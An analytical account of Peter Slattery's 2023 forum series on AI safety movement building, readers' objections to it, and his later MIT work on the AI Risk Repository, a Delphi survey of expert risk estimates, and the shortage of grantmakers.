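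Slattery had already heard from several people that their own surveys had been less useful than they expected. He mentioned this in comments on a study in which Vael Gates and a colleague tested which AI safety readings appealed to machine-learning researchers. He suggested asking communicators to predict the results beforehand, to show where intuition had failed. This would be a fair test of whether behavioural research adds anything to what practitioners already know. He also suggested a panel of machine-learning researchers. Gates thought an informal version might already exist and didn't see a panel as a major need, but expected it to matter more as more people ran surveys without coordinating.

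*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, was a later, small study of the kind Slattery wanted. An interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts about the field's overall strategy to learn which views were widely shared and which were contested. Like Slattery, the interviewer thought that many of the field's ideas existed only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Seventeen interviews can show the range of opinion and some of the reasons for it, but they are too few to give reliable percentages like those in Slattery's examples. If 13 of 17 randomly chosen experts supported a project, the true level of support could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 93%.

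### The 0.25% estimate

Slattery also used his three outcomes to estimate how far the community was from its potential. He imagined how things might look if, say, the US government were as worried about AI as the community was. By that standard, he thought, probably less than 5% of potentially valuable contributors were working on AI safety, those people were achieving less than 50% of their potential productivity, and the community had less than 10% of the best possible coordination. He multiplied the three:

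0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

He called the inputs "fuzzy estimates" and asked readers to challenge them. Each was an upper limit, so the result should be an upper limit too, though he described it as around 0.25%.

Fairly small changes to the inputs make a large difference. Someone a little more optimistic might choose 10%, 60% and 30%:

0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.018, or 1.8%

On Slattery's figures, the community could have 400 times its current impact. The second set gives about 56 times, roughly a seventh as much. Both sets are defensible because nobody has measured any of the inputs and it isn't clear what 10% of optimal coordination would look like.

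Multiplying Slattery's three figures is also an assumption. It makes sense up to a point, because a field with no contributors would produce nothing, however good its coordination. Averaging the figures would give 22%, but the same method would assign some output to an empty field. But multiplication implies that twenty times as many people would do twenty times as much good. If the most able and motivated people joined first, the existing 5% would already provide more than 5% of the possible value. For example, if output grows with the square root of the number of contributors, they would provide about 22% of it, and the total would rise from 0.25% to 1.1%. Multiplying also treats the factors as independent, but growth makes coordination harder. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs who might need to know about each other's work, while 2,000 people form almost two million.

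The formula also allows the largest gain from adding contributors. Their number can rise twentyfold, while coordination can rise tenfold and individual productivity can at most double from 50%. Yet Slattery said in Part 2 that he was unsure whether the community should speed up recruitment. The estimate can't resolve that doubt, because it leaves out the quality of the strategy and the harm that new people might do. It is best read as an expression of his view that there was a lot of room for improvement.

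### How readers responded

Interest fell as the series went on. On the EA Forum's *Ready Research* topic page, Part 1 has 73 karma and seven comments, Part 2 has 34 karma and no comments, and Part 3 has 22 karma and eight comments, all by Slattery. One of the eight headed a feedback thread, and the others were statements for readers to agree or disagree with by voting, such as that the community should do more fractional movement building and that clear priorities were an important bottleneck. He had also offered up to ten people $20 each in vouchers for helpful feedback.

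Votes were a poor substitute for the criticism he wanted because they can show that readers reject a claim but not why. Some of his statements also combined several claims. In one, he asked for general agreement with his whole process, so a reader who liked the emphasis on projects but doubted the need for non-technical staff had no good way to vote.

The length probably put people off. The forum's estimated reading time for Part 3 is 32 minutes, compared with seven for Grundy's post, which got 70 karma and ten comments. Her subject was more personal and easier to comment on, so the comparison is rough, but Slattery seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Five days after Part 3, he rewrote the main points as a short list of assumptions in *Please help me sense-check my assumptions* (Slattery, 2023), hoping for "better engagement and feedback".

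## Readers' objections and Slattery's later work, 2023 to 2026

Slattery posted the rewrite, which set out his assumptions, on 27 March 2023 and again offered vouchers for helpful feedback. It drew 27 comments, compared with eight on Part 3, though the two posts had almost the same karma (23 and 22). The debate was lively but involved few readers. Four readers wrote 15 of the comments, and two of those four wrote 13 of the 15.

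Five of his seven assumptions form a chain:

1. A lack of people, inputs and coordination is one of the things holding AI safety back.
2. Effective movement builders can increase all three, so the community needs more of them.
3. To get more of them, someone has to reduce the uncertainty about who should do what.
4. Reducing that uncertainty takes a shared understanding of the community's goals and priorities.
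5. Shared understanding takes shared language, because it is hard to survey people who use the same words differently.

The other two assumptions were that his series offered a basic foundation for this shared language that most readers agreed with, and that it was reasonable for him to spend part of his time on projects such as surveying the community. He admitted that he had received little feedback on the series, so he had little reason to think that most readers agreed with it.

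### Growth that does harm

Yonatan Cale replied the same day that some people think building up the AI safety community does more harm than good. The organisation Lightcone had just closed its shared office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes. One of its leaders, Oliver Habryka, no longer trusted the community he was helping to grow, partly because he thought it had played a large role in the founding of the leading AI companies.

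Cale argued that using a measure such as the number of people in the field is risky without a good explanation of how those people will help, but he didn't say that Habryka was right.

Slattery thought these concerns were valid but that it was too early to stop trying to improve movement building. Other people who seemed just as well informed supported it, and he wondered whether the two sides meant the same thing by the term. Habryka might be picturing unsupervised recruitment, whereas Slattery included work without recruitment, such as summarising resources, and wanted experts to supervise all of it. This difference probably explains only a little of the disagreement. Habryka was worried about where the whole community was heading, and supervision by its leading members would hardly reassure him.

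Cale's objection to counting contributors stands. Slattery could also have pointed out that Part 2 counts only people who make *positive* contributions, but whoever does the counting would still have to decide which contributions are positive, and that was the matter in dispute. He eventually conceded that a shared language would not separate good movement building from bad, and argued only that people need common concepts to discuss the question productively.

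### Choosing the experts

Slattery wanted experts to supervise projects and answer surveys. Cale asked how he would choose them, since some might be making the situation worse and would tell him they mainly needed more staff. Slattery replied that every field has this problem and that surveying credible experts is still better than ignoring them. Cale answered that Slattery hadn't explained who was credible. Slattery then suggested people who had published an AI safety paper, received funding to work on AI, or worked at a relevant organisation.

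These criteria are easy to check, but they include the people Cale was worried about. An engineer at a company racing to build more capable models could easily meet them. When Slattery asked whether it would have helped Cale to know that 85% of researchers recommended a certain research agenda, Cale said no, adding that he wouldn't be surprised if 85% of them also favoured research that advances AI capabilities.

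Slattery said nobody else he had talked to thought such a figure was useless. He asked whether it would help if users could see only the ratings of, say, ten researchers they found credible. But a newcomer who knows which ten to trust has already done much of the work that the survey was meant to save. His other reply was better, because it gave a reason to find out what experts think even if nobody follows their advice. He said that if 85% of safety researchers favoured advancing capabilities, it would change his mind on a lot of things and start an important debate.

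### Needs before vocabulary

Cale also found the whole plan "too meta". Finding a shared language reminded him of attempts to draw a graph of all human knowledge, which he said almost always fail. From what he knew of user research, he expected experts to give surprising answers if Slattery simply asked what they needed. They might want a better editor for writing papers, or someone to work out how to get Nobel laureates interested in AI safety. He asked for an example of a term Slattery wanted to add, such as "safety washing" (passing off other work as safety work).

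Slattery said he would happily work on the editor if that proved more urgent. He mainly wanted people to have the same thing in mind when he asked them about movement building, rather than to introduce new terms. One person might be thinking only of university camps, and another of operations and conference talks as well. He compared this with the early days of effective altruism, when someone who wanted to know which problems effective altruists considered most important would have found them all talking about "doing good" in different ways. Concepts such as cause areas and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) would have made it possible to ask.

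The comparison with QALYs explains Slattery's aim well, but it also exposes a weakness, because "contributors, contributions and coordination" is a set of headings rather than a unit. A health economist can use QALYs to compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug, but two people can agree on all three headings and still have no way to compare a mentoring scheme with a conference. A definition would still have made Slattery's survey questions clearer, but one paragraph at the top of the questionnaire could have supplied it.

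Linda Linsefors, an AI safety community builder, thought that a shared language sounded useful but didn't know what vocabulary Slattery was proposing. She said his posts were "really long" and she wasn't going to read them all, so she suggested a vocabulary list. Slattery fully accepted her criticism and said he would need to put the concepts in a more concise post.

### Consensus and groupthink

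Linsefors disagreed more deeply about rankings. If the community reached a consensus on which projects mattered most, she would suspect groupthink. She wanted community builders to learn about each other's work, form their own opinions, and ask which projects are good rather than which are "generally considered good". She feared that people who try to secure a career by picking projects that look good may end up doing harm.

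Slattery wanted newcomers to ask what others considered good, and then to think about what they agreed with. He said his own views on careers and donations would be worse without Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Few people would evaluate charities if they had to do it all themselves. He added that groupthink would be easier to notice and challenge in a published survey than in opinions scattered over many comment threads.

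He made the stronger argument about whether newcomers need guidance, but his examples support evaluating evidence rather than polling people. Charity evaluators examine costs and evidence, and their recommendations would be much less useful if they only asked a hundred effective altruists to name their favourite charity. Averaging opinions works best when people make different mistakes, but in a small community whose members read the same posts, many will make the same mistake.

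The thread also contained a small piece of evidence in his favour. Linsefors recommended a group that kept a list of projects for volunteers, but her first link led to a list of 54 communities, and Slattery said he would like to know which were more promising. When she posted the list of projects, a reader named Rebecca noticed that most had already launched and didn't seem to need help. Linsefors replied that some did, but a newcomer would have had no easy way to tell which.

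Linsefors liked fractional movement building and said about half the AI safety community builders she knew already worked that way. She advised Slattery to do some ordinary movement building before trying to organise the organisers. He agreed and planned to start within a few months. A reader called "more better", who was not working in AI safety, objected that Slattery already had plenty of experience and was right to look for a clearer theory of change.

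Slattery also posted two anonymous submissions, without answering either. One writer opposed building the field at all, arguing that spreading ideas about the dangers of AI had drawn people into developing it. The other complained that whenever someone made a reasonable proposal, a contrarian objected and the community went back to doing nothing. The second writer thought the community analysed problems well but understood psychology and policy change poorly, which was close to Slattery's original case for behavioural science.

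### The AI Risk Repository

According to his forum profile, Slattery went on to divide his time between research, communication and operations at MIT FutureTech, a mixture he considers "fractional movement building". He also recruits, and as peterslattery on the related forum LessWrong he has advertised jobs for researchers, an engineer, a designer and a head of operations. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the FutureTech project he helps to lead, lists him as engagement lead and Alexander Saeri as project director. Michael Noetel, who founded Ready Research with them, is a senior researcher there.

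The team's best-known work is the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks described in other people's reports and papers. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) started from the observation that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them in two ways. One classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The other sorts risks into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. The first version, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 frameworks.

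In an interview for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery said that the average framework covered only 34% of the subdomains of AI risk, and that even the most comprehensive covered 70%. Someone who had read one framework could therefore miss most of the subject. But the number of frameworks that mention a risk is a poor guide to its severity. Only 12% mentioned competitive dynamics, in which AI developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems, yet experts the team surveyed a year later put it among the most severe risks.

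The MIT AI Risk Initiative counts more than 370,000 website users and 360 citations for its work, including in the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports. The company Credo AI based its set of AI governance controls partly on the Repository. Website use doesn't show that anyone made a safer decision, but the audience is far larger than the one for Slattery's forum posts. This is also evidence against Cale's expectation that projects of this kind almost always fail. Cale's advice to start with users seems sounder, because Slattery said in the 2024 interview that when his team contacted people working on AI policy and risk evaluation, they also had difficulty because nobody had compiled the research.

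The link between the Repository and the shared language of 2023, which was for movement building rather than risks, is an inference from similar wording. The preprint *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) describes a "lack of shared understanding" as a problem and offers a "common frame of reference". In the interview, Slattery said he built the Repository to give newcomers an overview, to help people in policy and practice see where their work overlaps, and to support the team's research on how organisations respond to AI risks. None of these reasons refers to his plans for the AI safety community. The method has an older precedent in Ready Research's review of reviews and philanthropy database, and Emily Grundy, who worked with that group, is also an author of the Repository.

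### The Delphi study

The team's next large project was a survey of experts. Slattery had announced the idea in VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*, saying a later phase should show which risks most concern experts and which are most relevant to particular actors.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Slattery helped design the study, which the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded. To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. These criteria are stricter than those Slattery had offered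 Cale, but they still admit people who work at AI labs.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The average chances of catastrophe for four of the most severe risks were:

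| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance. The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

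Both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss count as catastrophes in the headline figure, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not a 10% chance of a million deaths. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standard a million deaths is at least a hundred times as bad as the loss. The 18 figures can't be combined without knowing how the risks are related. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, it would be no higher than the largest single figure, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues warned that the outcomes are probably correlated and that they had not estimated the joint probability.

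They also acknowledged that specialists in AI risk tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that worried experts may have been more likely to volunteer. The order of the top five risks means little, because their average severity scores run only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. The answers about mitigations are more useful. The experts expected modest efforts to cut the danger from competitive dynamics by more than half, but to leave a chance of over 10% for power centralisation, unemployment and environmental harm.

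The study resembles the expert panels Slattery had proposed in 2023 to find out which projects and skills the AI safety community needed. In the Delphi study, however, experts ranked dangers and said who should deal with them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies would work, so the study would be of little help to a funder choosing between a training course and a talent search. It is relevant to Linsefors's worry about groupthink. The experts first answered without seeing anyone else's views, and the data are public, so anyone can check how far individuals moved towards the average after seeing the group's answers.

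Forum readers paid the study little attention. Slattery (2026) announced it in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* on 11 June, and the post got 26 karma and one comment. The commenter, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, experts might be associating AI with dangers that would exist anyway. This is a good question, but it can't be answered from the study because both scenarios include AI. Nobody estimated how likely, say, a $100 billion cyberattack would be without AI.

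### The shortage of grantmakers

Slattery has since returned to the question of who should do what in AI safety, in comments about grantmakers. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from the funder Coefficient Giving, dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but very few people can find and vet projects for them.

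Slattery agreed and suggested recruiting people with a record of accurate forecasting. He also proposed that many people start by awarding very small grants or working part-time, and that funders then give the best of them larger budgets. He thought Coefficient Giving's standards were so high that promising people might not bother with a demanding application, especially if they didn't know whether they would be good at the job. The funder could also direct applicants who narrowly missed out to places where they could gain experience.

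This is the same explanation as in Part 3, where uncertainty and the difficulty of changing jobs kept capable people away, but the solution is more practical. People can try it without first agreeing on vocabulary, and someone who awards ten small grants will learn something about whether the work suits them.

It is hard to judge who has done well. Suppose one grantmaker picks outstanding projects 20% of the time and another 10% of the time. After 20 grants each, there is about a 25% chance that the better one will have no more successes than the other. It may also take years to tell which projects succeeded. Forecasters are easier to assess because many of their questions resolve within months. But Coefficient Giving also wants people who can persuade founders to start new projects, and a good forecasting record is no evidence that someone can do this.
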